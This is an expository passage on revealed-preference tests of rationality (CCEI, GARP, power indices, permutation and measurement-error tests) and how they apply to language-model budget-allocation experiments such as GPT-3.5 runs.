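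Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, reply that the score has an exact meaning in terms of cost. They prove that choices satisfy GARP at $e$ exactly when there is a continuous and increasing utility function for which the chooser could not, in any round, have reached the utility it got for less than a fraction $e$ of what it spent. A score of 0.80 therefore means that, for some such utility function, the chooser never wasted materially more than 20% of what it spent in any round. It also means that, for every continuous and increasing utility function, there is at least one round in which the chooser could have had the same utility for at least about 20% less.

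On this reading, the 20% describes the worst round, not the chooser's income as a whole. This reading also explains why savings from swapping don't count. Polisson and Quah imagine someone who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). Swapping the two purchases, so that the larger bundle was bought at the lower prices, would have saved money. But buying more at the higher prices isn't irrational if, for example, the second purchase is for a holiday, when the person wants more food.

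The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Echenique had seen an earlier version of this argument, called it the closest link between the CCEI and wasted income, and advised empirical papers to adopt its wording. Stated carefully, a score of 0.998 for a GPT-3.5 run means that, for some utility function, the model overspent by no more than about 0.2% in any round.

The reply does not address Echenique's other complaint, about ranking choosers. Suppose Alice and Bob each have two sets of tastes, the first leading them to spend 90% of the budget on the second good and the other to spend 90% on the first. Alice acts on the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. At the prices in the example, both have a CCEI of 0.80, though Alice is much more consistent. The Houtman-Maks index does separate them, because removing one of Alice's ten choices makes the rest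 consistent, whereas five of Bob's must be removed. Similarly, a language model that misreads one price can get the same CCEI as a model that keeps switching between two rules.

The CCEI can even rank choices backwards. In another example with four goods, one set of tastes leads to spending only on the first two goods, and the other only on the last two. As spending under each set becomes concentrated on a single good, the two sets of tastes move further apart, but the CCEI rises from about 0.42 to 0.50, which indicates greater consistency. Echenique shows that Varian's index and the money pump index share this problem, and recommends reporting several indices together with their strengths and weaknesses.

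There is no natural cutoff for a good score. Varian suggested 0.95 "for sentimental reasons", because statisticians are used to that number. Economists have since developed statistical tests for error and benchmarks from simulated random choice to judge whether a score is high.

### Perfect scores for poor choices

In the risk task, a chooser that buys (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) spends 100 points for an equal chance of getting 20 or 40. It could have bought the same gamble as (40, 20) for 80 points and used the other 20 to increase both payoffs. The first choice is dominated, meaning that a better one was available whatever the chooser's attitude to risk. GARP does not rule out dominated choices because it does not take the odds into account. The investor who always buys only Asset A makes a dominated choice every time A is the more expensive asset, and still has a CCEI of 1.

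Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, looked for dominated choices in three large experiments with people, one Dutch and two American. All three used 25 budgets and two equally likely payoffs. People with a perfect CCEI made dominated choices in 36%, 31% and 22% of rounds, compared with 34%, 32% and 24% for all participants, so a perfect score was almost no help in predicting whether someone avoided them. Some of these choices were probably imprecise clicks by people who aimed for equal payoffs but ended up with slightly more of the expensive asset. The CCEI was also a poor measure of whether people bought relatively less of an asset as its relative price rose.

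The explanation lies in how the CCEI corrects choices. It makes budgets smaller but leaves relative prices alone. Expected utility theory, in which a chooser weights the utility of each payoff by its probability, is mostly about the response to relative prices. Echenique and colleagues therefore ask how badly a chooser would have to misperceive relative prices for its choices to maximise expected utility, assuming it dislikes risk. They multiply each price by an error $\varepsilon$ and, in every round, require

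$$\frac{1}{1+e} \le \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2} \le 1+e .$$

Their index $e_*$ is the smallest $e$ that can account for the choices, so 0 is a perfect score. They prove that the index would have the same value if it measured errors in the perceived odds, or random shifts in the utility of each payoff, instead of misjudged prices. In the Dutch experiment the median was 2.73, so half the participants would have had to misjudge a relative price by a factor of at least 3.73 in some round.

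The investor who buys only Asset A scores badly on this index. If A is ever ten times as expensive as B, the choice fits expected utility only if the investor saw A as no more expensive than B, so $e_*$ is at least 9. But the index would not detect the proportional rule that GPT-3.5 may have followed, because that rule maximizes $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, which is an expected utility when the odds are equal.

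Like the CCEI, $e_*$ depends on the worst round. To see how much this mattered, Echenique and colleagues recalculated it after removing one and then two choices from each person's data, trying every combination and keeping the lowest result. Scores necessarily improved, but the relationships between $e_*$ and the CCEI, age and cognitive ability stayed much the same. An index that averaged the errors over all rounds gave similar results. These checks support the comparisons between groups of people but offer less reassurance about any one person's score.

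Small deviations are a bigger problem for $e_*$ than for the CCEI. The near-tie chooser buys half a unit too much of the expensive asset and the original chooser buys 20 units too much, but both have an $e_*$ of 1. This is because both would have to see a price ratio of 2 as a ratio of 1, and the quantities don't affect the score. Moving the near-tie chooser's first bundle to (34, 33) removes the GARP violation but leaves $e_*$ at 1, because the chooser still buys too much of the expensive asset in the second choice.

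Echenique and colleagues describe a simpler check that needs no new index, in which Syngjoo Choi and coauthors added a mirror image of every choice to the data. If two assets are equally likely to pay, someone who bought $(a, b)$ at prices $(p, q)$ should be willing to buy $(b, a)$ at prices $(q, p)$. The CCEI of all 50 choices, original and mirrored, then penalises dominated choices too. For an investor who buys only A at prices (2, 1), the mirrored pair alone brings the score down to 0.5. Researchers could run this check on existing answers from any language-model risk task with equal odds.

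### The score as a training penalty

Andrews proposes using 1 − CCEI to evaluate and train language models. A developer would score a model's answers to automatically generated budgets and penalise the model when its CCEI falls below 1. Andrews prefers the CCEI to the money pump index because the latter can jump after a tiny change in an answer, which makes it awkward to use as a training penalty.

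This choice brings back the problem of ties, since a model could violate GARP and still have a CCEI of 1. Andrews proves a lemma under which, with probability 1, the CCEI equals 1 exactly when the choices satisfy GARP. The lemma assumes that the experimenter draws each round's prices independently from a continuous distribution, that each answer depends only on the prices and budget in its own round, and that the model always spends its full budget, which is fixed or drawn independently of the prices.

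A tie occurs when the bundle $x^s$ from one round and the prices $p^t$ from another make $p^t \cdot x^s$ exactly equal to the budget. With two goods, this confines the price pair to a single line in the plane of possible prices, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability 0 of landing on a given line. There are only finitely many pairs of rounds, so with probability 1 there are no ties. Every comparison in a violating cycle is then strict, so the highest cost ratio in the cycle is below 1. The CCEI can't exceed that ratio, so it is also below 1.

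Actual experiments meet these conditions only roughly. Prompts give prices to only a few digits, so exact ties are possible, though rare. GPT-3.5 also answered all its rounds in one conversation, where earlier prices could influence later answers. Running each round in a separate conversation would prevent this. For evaluation, the simplest remedy is to report the GARP verdict next to the score.

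Andrews would also describe each problem in several ways and penalize the model for contradictions between the descriptions, as in a pooled test. The contexts would range from groceries to retirement savings. A second model could search for budgets on which the first one fails. One difficulty is that the CCEI depends on a single comparison. Improving any choice outside the worst cycle leaves the penalty unchanged, so a model with many violations would get feedback on only a few of its answers at a time. Varian's index or the minimum cost index would give it feedback on more answers at once.

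For choices under uncertainty, Andrews offers a related score that tests for expected utility and ignores small differences between payoffs. It gives the near-tie chooser about 0.985 and the original chooser 0.5, while $e_*$ does not distinguish the two. But the score allows any beliefs about the odds. The investor who buys only Asset A passes again because the purchases are consistent with being almost certain that A will pay, even though the prompt says the chance is 50%. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no revealed-preference test of this kind on a language model's choices.

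Andrews proposes the penalty without training a model on it. If someone did, a high score would show that the training had worked on similar questions, but it would be weaker evidence of stable preferences than the same score from a model not trained on the penalty. This is because the penalty rewards any consistent rule, such as always spending half the budget on each good. A model that learned this rule would also give the same answer under every wording and satisfy expected utility. To detect this, an experimenter would have to change the goal the model is given. Asked to invest for someone who wants no risk, the model would still buy (50, 25) at prices (1, 2), when about 33 of each asset would have guaranteed the same payoff either way.

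## How easily an unthinking chooser can pass

A pass is good evidence of consistency only if an inconsistent chooser would probably have failed. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, point out that when choices satisfy GARP, it is hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or nearly any choices would have passed. A test's power is the chance that it detects an inconsistent chooser, which depends on the budgets and on the kind of inconsistent chooser assumed.

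### Where the budget lines cross

With two goods, the bundles that use up a budget form a line, and two choices can contradict each other only if their lines meet. With 100 points, the lines for prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) cross at 33.3 units of each good. The choices then violate rationality only if the chooser spends more than two thirds of its points on the more expensive good in both rounds. A chooser that divides its points at random has a one in three chance of doing this in each round, so it fails one time in nine. With prices (1, 2) and (1, 3), the lines meet only where the whole budget goes to the first good, so the random chooser has almost no chance of failing.

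For prices $(1, k)$ and $(k, 1)$, the random chooser fails with probability $1/(1+k)^2$. That is under 1% when one good costs ten times as much as the other, and 23% when it costs 10% more. A random chooser is therefore more likely to fail when the prices are similar, but the violations are small. In the 10% case, the pair cannot lower the CCEI below about 0.91.

A full experiment offers many more chances for a contradiction. Its 25 rounds contain 300 pairs, so a random chooser failed 99.9% of the time in the GPT-3.5 design.

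### Comparison with random choice

That 99.9% comes from a benchmark that Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987, building on Gary Becker's idea of an irrational consumer who picks at random from the budget line. *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests* (Hjertstrand, 2019) sets out the steps. For each round, a program draws a random share of the budget for each good and converts the shares into quantities at that round's prices. It then checks the whole set of choices against GARP and repeats the process many times with new random shares. The power of the test is the fraction of simulated choosers who fail.

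Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, which Beatty and Crawford applied to consumer choice, combines this figure with the results of real choosers:

$$\text{predictive success} = \text{pass rate} - (1 - \text{Bronars power}).$$

The part in brackets is the fraction of all possible choices that would pass. A predictive success of zero means real choosers pass no more often than random ones. If everyone passed the two-round test at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), predictive success would be only 0.11, because 89% of random choosers pass it too. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, random choosers hardly ever passed, so predictive success, at 0.95 for the model's risk choices and 0.61 for people's, was almost the same as the pass rate.

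Hjertstrand notes that several economists consider uniform random choice too naive an alternative to rationality, though it remains the most popular one because few others work with the same data. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, object that it ignores where people actually choose. If the budget lines cross far from those choices, random choosers will commit violations there, but the test is unlikely to catch inconsistent people. They compare Andreoni and Miller's experiment on generosity with a later one on gambles, which had more budgets and found more violations. But they consider the generosity experiment the more efficient design, because its participants' choices clustered around where the budget lines crossed.

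One remedy, used by Chen and colleagues, is to build artificial choosers by mixing the answers of real ones. But when the real choosers are as alike as the GPT-3.5 runs were, mixing their answers creates few contradictions, so the method is a weak test of whether the budgets can detect inconsistent choices.

Hjertstrand's own remedy is a chooser who is only partly random. Its share of spending on each good is

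$$w = (1-\lambda)\, w^{\text{observed}} + \lambda\, w^{\text{random}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of the budget it allocates at random. Suppose a chooser normally spends half on each good. In the two-round test, it never fails if $\lambda$ is a third, fails about 3% of the time if $\lambda$ is a half, and fails 11% of the time if $\lambda$ is 1. A researcher can plot the power for every $\lambda$, but Hjertstrand leaves readers to decide how much randomness is a lot. The same calculation on a language model's answers would show how erratic the model could have been without the test noticing.

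### How close a pass came to failing

Andreoni and colleagues also propose indices that measure power without assuming any particular irrational chooser. Their Afriat Power Index applies to choices that satisfy GARP, and measures how much the budgets would have to grow before a violation appeared. It reverses the CCEI by raising $e$ from 1 until GARP fails, instead of lowering it until GARP holds. For example, the choices (40, 30) at prices (1, 2) and (30, 40) at prices (2, 1) satisfy GARP. Each bundle cost 100 and would have cost 110 in the other round, so the budgets have to grow by 10% to produce a violation. For (34, 33) and (33, 34) at the same prices, 1% is enough.

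The larger the figure, the weaker the test. The chooser from the opening section who always puts 80 points into the lower-paying asset passes at prices (1, 2) and (1, 3). At those prices the budgets would have to grow by 40%, so the pass is weak evidence of rationality.

Small values are harder to interpret. If a 1% change in the budgets would turn a pass into a violation, the budget lines were well placed to catch mistakes, but a tiny error in the recorded answers could also have changed the result. Like the CCEI, the index depends on a single comparison, so one well-placed pair of budgets can make a weak experiment look sensitive.

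### Who has to prove what

A standard GARP test treats a chooser as rational until it finds a violation. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) reverse the burden of proof by assuming that the chooser is random and accepting that it is approximately maximising utility only if the evidence is strong. They argue that nobody should treat a set of choices as the product of utility maximisation if it cannot be distinguished from random behaviour.

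The random chooser picks the proportions of the goods, such as two units of A for each unit of B, without regard to prices, so the proportions from one round were equally likely in any other. The test keeps the budgets fixed, shuffles the proportions among the rounds, scales each bundle to use up its new budget, and calculates the CCEI. The p-value is the fraction of arrangements that score at least as high as the real one. In an example with nine choices and a CCEI of 0.984, 2.49% of the 362,880 possible arrangements scored at least as high, which is enough to reject randomness at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

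This gives each chooser its own cutoff, which can differ a lot from the usual 0.95. Cherchye and colleagues tested 494 American households on their grocery purchases over up to 26 four-week periods. The average CCEI was 0.95, but they could reject random choice at the 1% level for only 10% of the households. They could reject it for 72% of the 76 people in a laboratory experiment who each made 50 choices about giving money away.

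The test needs enough rounds. Two choices have only two arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5. Cherchye and colleagues simulated choosers whose choices satisfied GARP at $e = 0.99$. With two goods, they could reject randomness at the 5% level for 2% of these choosers after six rounds, 63% after ten and all of them after 20. The 25 rounds of a typical language-model experiment should therefore be enough.

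Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, keep rationality as the starting assumption and ask how many rounds it takes to detect a departure of a given size. They compare a shopper who passes on ten purchases to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. Their method assumes that the experimenter draws prices at random and that the chooser follows a smooth rule, meaning that its choices change by at most $L$ times as much as the prices and budget do. With enough rounds, any equally smooth rule that fits the choices must be close to the chooser's real one. If the real rule is further than $\varepsilon$, on average, from every rational rule, then no rational rule fits and the choices violate GARP. With $\ell$ goods, the number of rounds that is enough to catch such a chooser with probability at least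 $1-\delta$ is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln^2\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)\left(\frac{L}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\ell+1} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With two goods, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the main term of the bound by more than 32. This bound is an upper limit on the number of rounds needed, so fewer may be enough in practice. Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems mainly as existence results, because researchers rarely know $L$.

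The frequentist approach covers a wider range of irrational choosers, including systematic ones, and can guide the design of an experiment. The permutation test rules out only one kind of irrationality, but it needs no unknown constant and works on answers already collected. It is also safer for language models, because a model that jumps from an even split to all-or-nothing after a small change in price breaks the frequentist approach's smoothness assumption.

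### Rules that always pass

Neither approach deals with a chooser who follows a fixed arithmetic rule without considering what the goods are. Three such rules pass GARP at any prices because each maximises a utility function. In the table, $a$ and $b$ are the quantities of the two goods.

| Rule | Bundle at prices (1, 2) | Utility function it maximises | Economists' name for the function |
|---|---|---|---|
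| Spend half on each good | (50, 25) | $a \times b$ | Cobb-Douglas |
| Buy equal quantities | (33.3, 33.3) | the smaller of $a$ and $b$ | Leontief |
| Spend everything on the cheaper good | (100, 0) | $a + b$ | Perfect substitutes |

With a fixed budget, $a \times b$ is largest when the chooser spends the same amount on each good. If only the smaller quantity counts, extra units of the other good are wasted. If the goods count equally, the cheaper one always gives more for the money.

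These rules all belong to one family. When the two goods have equal weight, the formula that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5's answers gives the first good a share of the budget equal to

$$\text{share}_1 = \frac{1}{(p_1/p_2)^r + 1}.$$

Setting $r$ to 0 gives the half-and-half rule, and setting it to −1 gives equal quantities. As $r$ grows without limit, the formula approaches the rule of buying only the cheaper good. At $r = 1$ it divides points in proportion to returns, as GPT-3.5 may have done. Choices made using any fixed value of $r$ from −1 upwards pass GARP. An estimate of $r$ therefore shows which rule fits a model's answers, but not whether the model weighed anything in choosing them.

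In the GPT-3.5 design, a one-line program following any of these rules would have a predictive success of 0.999. That is higher than GPT-3.5 achieved in any domain, and well above the best human figure of 0.79. The 99.9% failure rate of random choosers makes it very unlikely that GPT-3.5 was choosing at random, but it doesn't help determine whether the model was following a rule like these.

The permutation test does catch one of the rules, buying equal quantities. A chooser who follows it has the same proportions in every round, so shuffling them changes nothing and the p-value is 1. Cherchye and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish such a chooser from a random one. They add that the test could easily shuffle shares of spending instead of proportions of goods. Then the half-and-half rule would get a p-value of 1, so running both versions would catch both rules. The rule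 of buying only the cheaper good would still pass, because its purchases depend heavily on prices.

Someone who weighs a trade-off gives up some of one good for another because of what each is worth to them. The rules in the table use only the two prices, so they give the same answer whether the goods are meat and tomatoes or money now and money later. Random choosers fail because their answers don't depend on prices in any orderly way. If a model does better than random choosers, its answers have some order, but a simple formula can produce orderly answers too.

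### Designs that would catch more

Adding budgets makes a test harder for random choosers to pass, but Crawford and Tian (2026) find in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that adding goods generally makes it easier. In their example with two budgets, 18% of random choosers fail when there are two goods and about 5% when there are three. They prove that if the number of budgets stays fixed, the fraction that fails shrinks exponentially towards zero as the number of goods grows. The theorem assumes that prices keep varying across goods, and it does not rule out exceptions when there are few goods.

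Random choosers seldom produce a cycle when they have many goods to buy. In at least one of a cycle's comparisons, the goods must on average have been more expensive when the chooser took the preferred bundle than when it took the other one. The chooser could then have afforded the other bundle only if that bundle was concentrated on goods that had not become more expensive. Random spending across many goods is seldom that concentrated, much as a long run of coin flips seldom comes up nearly all heads.

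Crawford and Tian simulated random choosers facing price variation matched to grocery purchases in Denver. With ten rounds, more than 90% of them passed once there were nine goods. Even with 50 rounds, 95% passed once there were 20 goods. Fewer passed when prices were drawn the way Chen and colleagues drew theirs, but 60% still did with 25 rounds and 20 goods. A language model might find a task with 20 goods harder than one with two because it involves more arithmetic, but passing it would be weaker evidence of rationality.

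Researchers who want to use many goods can recover some power by testing a narrower theory. They sort the goods into groups and require the choices within each group to satisfy GARP too. With 24 goods and ten rounds, nearly every random chooser passes the ordinary test. Crawford and Tian found that at most 73% pass the narrower test with three groups of eight, and at most 7% with six groups of four.

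Choosing each new budget in response to earlier answers can also make the test harder for a random chooser to pass. Suppose a model with 100 to spend buys (50, 25) at prices (1, 2). If the next prices are (2, 1), that bundle would cost 125, which is over budget, so no second choice can contradict the first. If the next prices are (1.2, 1.6), the bundle would cost exactly 100, so the model could buy it again. The first good is now relatively more expensive, so buying more than 50 units of it would be a violation, and a random chooser would do this 40% of the time.

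But the price changes need to be modest. Crawford and Tian simulated a design that makes the bundle chosen in one round exactly affordable in the next but otherwise draws prices at random. With ten goods and 20 rounds, 97% of random choosers passed, compared with 77% when the budgets did not depend on earlier choices. Extreme prices sometimes moved a budget so far in or out that it crossed few of the others.

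None of these designs can catch the rules in the table, because the rules pass at any prices and have equivalents for any number of goods. Testing for expected utility is stricter than testing GARP, and in simulations by Gauthier and colleagues it detected small departures from rationality with far fewer rounds. But when the two assets in the risk task are equally likely to pay, all three rules satisfy expected utility too. Buying equal quantities suits an investor who can't tolerate any risk, buying the cheaper asset suits one who doesn't mind risk, and the half-and-half rule suits one in between.

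An experimenter can also distinguish the rules from real weighing of the options by changing the odds instead of the model's goal. Suppose Asset A pays 80% of the time and Asset B 20%. At equal prices, the half-and-half rule still buys 50 of each, though most investors would want more of A. If A becomes slightly more expensive, the cheaper-good rule puts everything into B, even though B pays far less often. Buying equal quantities would still be reasonable for a very cautious investor, so detecting the half-and-half rule still requires giving the model a different goal, such as maximizing the average payoff.

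## Telling a real violation from an error in the data

A failed test can be as misleading as a pass. If a laboratory participant clicks on the wrong point, or a program misreads a language model's reply, the experimenter tests a choice that the chooser didn't intend. Measurement error is a gap between the recorded choice and the intended one, or between the actual price and the one the chooser perceived. GARP doesn't allow for such errors. *Testing Utility Maximization with Measurement Errors in the Data* (Jones and Edgerton, 2009) describes this as a weakness of revealed-preference tests, which are otherwise attractive because they don't assume a particular form of utility function.

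### Why exact tests fail too many choosers

Random errors do not cancel out in a GARP test, because a single contradiction fails the whole set of choices. The chooser from the opening section intends to buy (34, 33) at prices (1, 2) and (33, 34) at prices (2, 1), which narrowly passes. If the recorded amount of the cheaper good in each round is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 3 units, and the rest of the budget goes to the other good, the recorded choices contradict each other 17% of the time. This happens when the recorded amount of the cheaper good is below 33.3 units, where the budget lines cross, in both rounds. With the same errors, a chooser who intends to buy (40, 30) and (30, 40) fails only about once in 6,000 attempts, because those choices are further from the crossing point.

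More rounds give errors more chances to cause a contradiction. Dembo (2019), in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, proves that if a rational chooser's answers contain any random error, the probability of passing the rationality test falls towards zero as the number of choices grows. The proof assumes that the budgets overlap enough to allow contradictions and that the errors can be large enough to produce them.

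Small measurement errors can make a test reject many consumers who meet its condition, even in short data sets. In *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2017) simulated 2,000 consumers who bought 17 goods over four periods and discounted the future at a constant rate. They then changed each purchase by a random amount of up to 3%. An exact test of constant discounting wrongly rejected 53% of the consumers when discount rates varied between people, and 79% when nobody discounted the future. Constant discounting is a stricter condition than GARP, so a GARP test would have rejected fewer.

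### Varian's significance test

In 1985 Hal Varian proposed a way to judge whether error could explain a violation. It starts by assuming that the chooser's true choices satisfy GARP and that the recorded ones fail only because of error. According to Aguiar and Kashaev, Varian took prices as accurate and assumed that the errors in quantities are normally distributed with a known standard deviation $\sigma$.

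With two goods and a fixed budget, a single number describes each choice. Let $a^t$ be the recorded amount of the cheaper good in round $t$. The method searches all the consistent sets of choices for the one closest to the recorded set, and divides the squared distance by the variance of the error:

$$S = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\min_{z}\,\sum_t (z^t - a^t)^2, \quad \text{where the adjusted choices } z \text{ satisfy GARP.}$$

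If the true choices are consistent, this search includes them, so the smallest adjustment cannot be larger than the actual errors. The sum of the squared errors, divided by $\sigma^2$, follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per round. For two rounds, it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. A value of $S$ above 5.99 is therefore good evidence that the true choices were inconsistent too.

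Suppose the errors in the running example have a standard deviation of 3 units. The near-tie chooser from the discussion of the CCEI buys (33, 33.5) at prices (1, 2) and (33.5, 33) at prices (2, 1). Adding 0.33 units of the cheaper good to either choice moves it to the point where the budget lines cross, and adding any more removes the violation. The statistic is $(0.33/3)^2$, or about 0.01, so error could easily explain the violation. The chooser who buys (20, 40) and (40, 20) needs a shift of 13.3 units, which gives a statistic of about 19.8. If the true choices were consistent, a value that high would occur less than once in 19,000 attempts.

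If the experimenter doesn't know $\sigma$, the same calculation gives the smallest standard deviation at which error is still a plausible explanation. This is the square root of the ratio of the smallest sum of squared shifts to the critical value. Readers can then decide whether errors of that size are believable.

| Recorded choices | Smallest shift | Statistic if $\sigma$ = 3 | 5% critical value | $\sigma$ needed to explain the violation |
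|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 0.33 units | 0.01 | 5.99 | 0.14 units |
| Clear violation | 13.3 units | 19.8 | 5.99 | 5.4 units |
| Clear violation among 25 choices | 13.3 units | 19.8 | 37.65 | 2.2 units |

The last row adds 23 choices that need no adjustment. The statistic stays at 19.8, but the critical value rises because it now allows for errors in 25 choices instead of two. The test no longer rejects consistency, although the two contradictory choices are unchanged. A typical 25-round run can therefore pass this test even if it contains a pair of choices that would clearly fail on its own.

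The test is also conservative. In the two-round case, it rejects only if both recorded amounts are at least 7.3 units below the crossing point, and a consistent chooser intends at least one of them to be above it. The false rejection rate is therefore at most about 0.7% rather than 5%. If a chooser intends (20, 40) and (40, 20), the test still rejects about 95% of the time.

Searching all consistent data sets takes a lot of computation. *On Testing for Revealed Preference Conditions* (Tsur, 1989) gives a quicker version that adjusts the amount spent in each round instead of the quantities. It shrinks the budget of each choice involved in a violation until the violation disappears, then adds up the squared logarithms of the adjustments. In the clear violation, the method shrinks both budgets to 80%, so error in spending would need a standard deviation of about 13% to explain it. This overstates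 the error needed, because shrinking only one budget would also remove the violation and would lower the figure to about 9%.

Tsur applied the method to purchases of four types of meat in Spain over 150 months, 33 of which were involved in violations. Errors with a standard deviation well below 1% of spending would have been enough to explain the violations. Tsur thought the real errors were probably larger and concluded that they were not significant. But nobody had measured how much of the variation in spending was error, so this was a judgement. The method is also a poor fit for budget tasks, where total spending is exactly 100 points and any error is in how the chooser divides them.

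### Slips and misread prices in the laboratory

Shopping records contain errors such as forgotten purchases and unrecorded discounts. Experiments record every choice by computer, and Hammond and Traub (2012), in *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference*, argue that errors of observation can "hardly" explain violations there. They also warn that allowing for mistakes makes a test easier to pass. In their example, someone chooses (64, 20) at prices (1.25, 1), then chooses at random at prices (1, 1.25). The second choice is consistent with the first 56% of the time, or 78% if the test accepts a CCEI of 0.9.

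However, even a perfectly recorded click may not show what the person wanted. When Vered Kurtz-David and colleagues asked people to click on a marked target on a budget line, they sometimes missed. Aguiar and Kashaev checked the data from 23 participants in 27 trials and found that the misses averaged roughly zero. In another task, participants had to find given coordinates on the line without a marker, and their errors of perception also averaged out.

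Aguiar and Kashaev base their test on this kind of evidence. They note that some set of errors can make any data consistent, so a test has no power unless it restricts the errors. Varian did this by assuming normally distributed errors of known size. Aguiar and Kashaev assume only that the errors are centred, meaning they average zero across participants in each round. The errors can be large, follow any distribution and depend on one another.

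For each participant, the test considers every set of intended choices, or of perceived prices, that would satisfy GARP. It then checks whether some mixture of these sets makes the errors average zero for every good in every round. If the average errors are too far from zero under every mixture, the test rejects utility maximisation for the group.

Aguiar and Kashaev applied their test to an experiment by David Ahn and colleagues in which 154 people each divided 100 tokens between three assets 50 times. Only 13% passed GARP exactly, which suggests that most people don't maximise utility. But when Aguiar and Kashaev allowed for misperceived prices, the test statistic was 17.9, far below the critical value of 179.6, so they could not reject the hypothesis that everyone was maximising utility. When they allowed only for slips of the hand, the statistic was 299.1 and they rejected the hypothesis.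 Hammond and Traub's scepticism therefore seems right for slips of the hand, but not for misperceived prices.

Failing to reject utility maximisation is weaker than confirming it, because centring only requires people's intended choices to average to the recorded ones. Suppose everyone in a large group chooses (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and (40, 20) at prices (2, 1). Half of them could have intended (40, 30) and then (50, 0), and the other half (0, 50) and then (30, 40). Both patterns satisfy GARP, and they average to the recorded choices. The test would not reject utility maximisation, even though every participant's recorded choices clearly violate GARP. The test would reject utility maximisation if everyone chose (10, 45) and then (45, 10), because a consistent chooser must buy at least 33.3 units of the cheaper good in one of the rounds, and these people average a total of only 20 across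 both.

There is also evidence that people misperceive prices in a systematic way. In *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016) had people divide money between themselves and someone else at 41 sets of prices. For the choices most often involved in violations, they calculated the prices that would have made each choice consistent with the person's other choices. For most participants these prices were less extreme than the real ones, as if people had underreacted to very high and very low prices. The researchers found the same tendency in data from two earlier experiments, one of them on risk.

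If every participant faces the same extreme price in a given round, this tendency breaks the centring assumption, because everyone errs in the same direction. If participants face different prices, the assumption may still hold, since some will see their price as lower than it is and others as higher. The errors could then average zero even though they depend heavily on the price.

Whether to count violations caused by misread prices depends on the purpose of the test. Someone studying what people want would try to remove the effect of a confusing display, but someone deciding whether to let a language model manage money would want to count these violations, because misreading prices would cost money whatever the model's preferences.

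### Rare but large mistakes

A normal distribution makes large errors extremely unlikely, but someone who clicks on the wrong side of the screen may be off by half the budget. Dembo models such mistakes by assuming that each recorded choice is the true one with probability $1-\pi$ and a random pick from the budget with probability $\pi$. The error rate $\pi$ measures how often the chooser makes mistakes, regardless of their size.

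Dembo shows that three common indices don't measure how often a person makes mistakes. As the number of choices grows, the CCEI approaches a limit that depends on which errors are possible but not on how often they happen, so someone who errs once in 100 choices would eventually get the same score as someone who errs once in four. Varian's index depends partly on the person's true preferences, so two people with the same error rate can get different values. The Houtman-Maks index, which counts the choices that must be discarded to make the rest consistent, underestimates the number of errors because some mistakes don't create an inconsistency.

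A model that answers 100 questions tends to have a lower CCEI than one that answers 25, even if both make mistakes at the same rate. Researchers should therefore compare scores only between choosers who faced the same number of similar budgets, or else estimate the error rate itself.

Dembo's method for finding errors removes the choice involved in the most pairwise contradictions, recounts the contradictions, and repeats until none remain. In simulations with 200 choices and an error rate of 30%, about 90% of the choices it removed were real errors, and it found 63% of all the errors. With 25 choices, those figures fell to 74% and 28%, so the method would miss most of the errors in a typical language-model run.

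We can also estimate $\pi$ by assuming a distribution for the mistakes. Among 47 people who chose between risky assets in the laboratory, the middle half had error rates between 5% and 14.5%. At those rates, the chance of making 25 choices without a mistake is between 2% and 28%. GPT-3.5 had no violations in 95% of its risk runs under the standard wording. If every mistake had caused a violation, its error rate would be about one in 500 answers, but the true rate could be higher because many mistakes cause no violation.

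### When a violation is safe from error

Sometimes no statistical test is necessary because the errors are too small to change the result. Aguiar and Kashaev show that a data set that passes will still pass after small errors if every Afriat inequality holds with some margin. This requires a limit on the size of the errors but no assumption about their average. For the choices (40, 30) and (30, 40), each inequality has a margin of 10 points. Their general formula guarantees a pass if neither choice is off by more than about 0.67 units of the cheaper good. This limit is very cautious, since the pair still passes with errors of up to 6.7 units in both choices.

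The clear violation in the running example would remain under any error smaller than 13.3 units, while an error of 0.34 units could remove the near-tie violation. An experimenter who knows the largest possible error can therefore identify which violations that error could explain.

Rounding is the easiest error to assess because its size has a known limit, which is half a point if a language model has to answer in whole points. At prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), a model whose preferred answer is 33.4 points in the cheaper asset each time would be consistent, but it has to answer 33, which makes its choices narrowly inconsistent. Rounding could never turn a consistent chooser into one who buys (20, 40) and (40, 20), even on a menu in steps of five points, where the error can reach 2.5 points.

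### Errors in a language model's answers

A language model's recorded answers can differ from what it would usually choose, or from what it would choose if it read the prices correctly. Sampling noise is the closest match to Varian's errors. At any temperature above 0, the model may put 34 points in an asset on one attempt and 31 on the next. If the errors are independent and vary around a typical answer, Varian's test applies directly.

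The independence of the errors is doubtful when the model answers all 25 rounds in one conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones. The chi-squared critical values would then be wrong, because 25 related errors contain less information than 25 independent ones.

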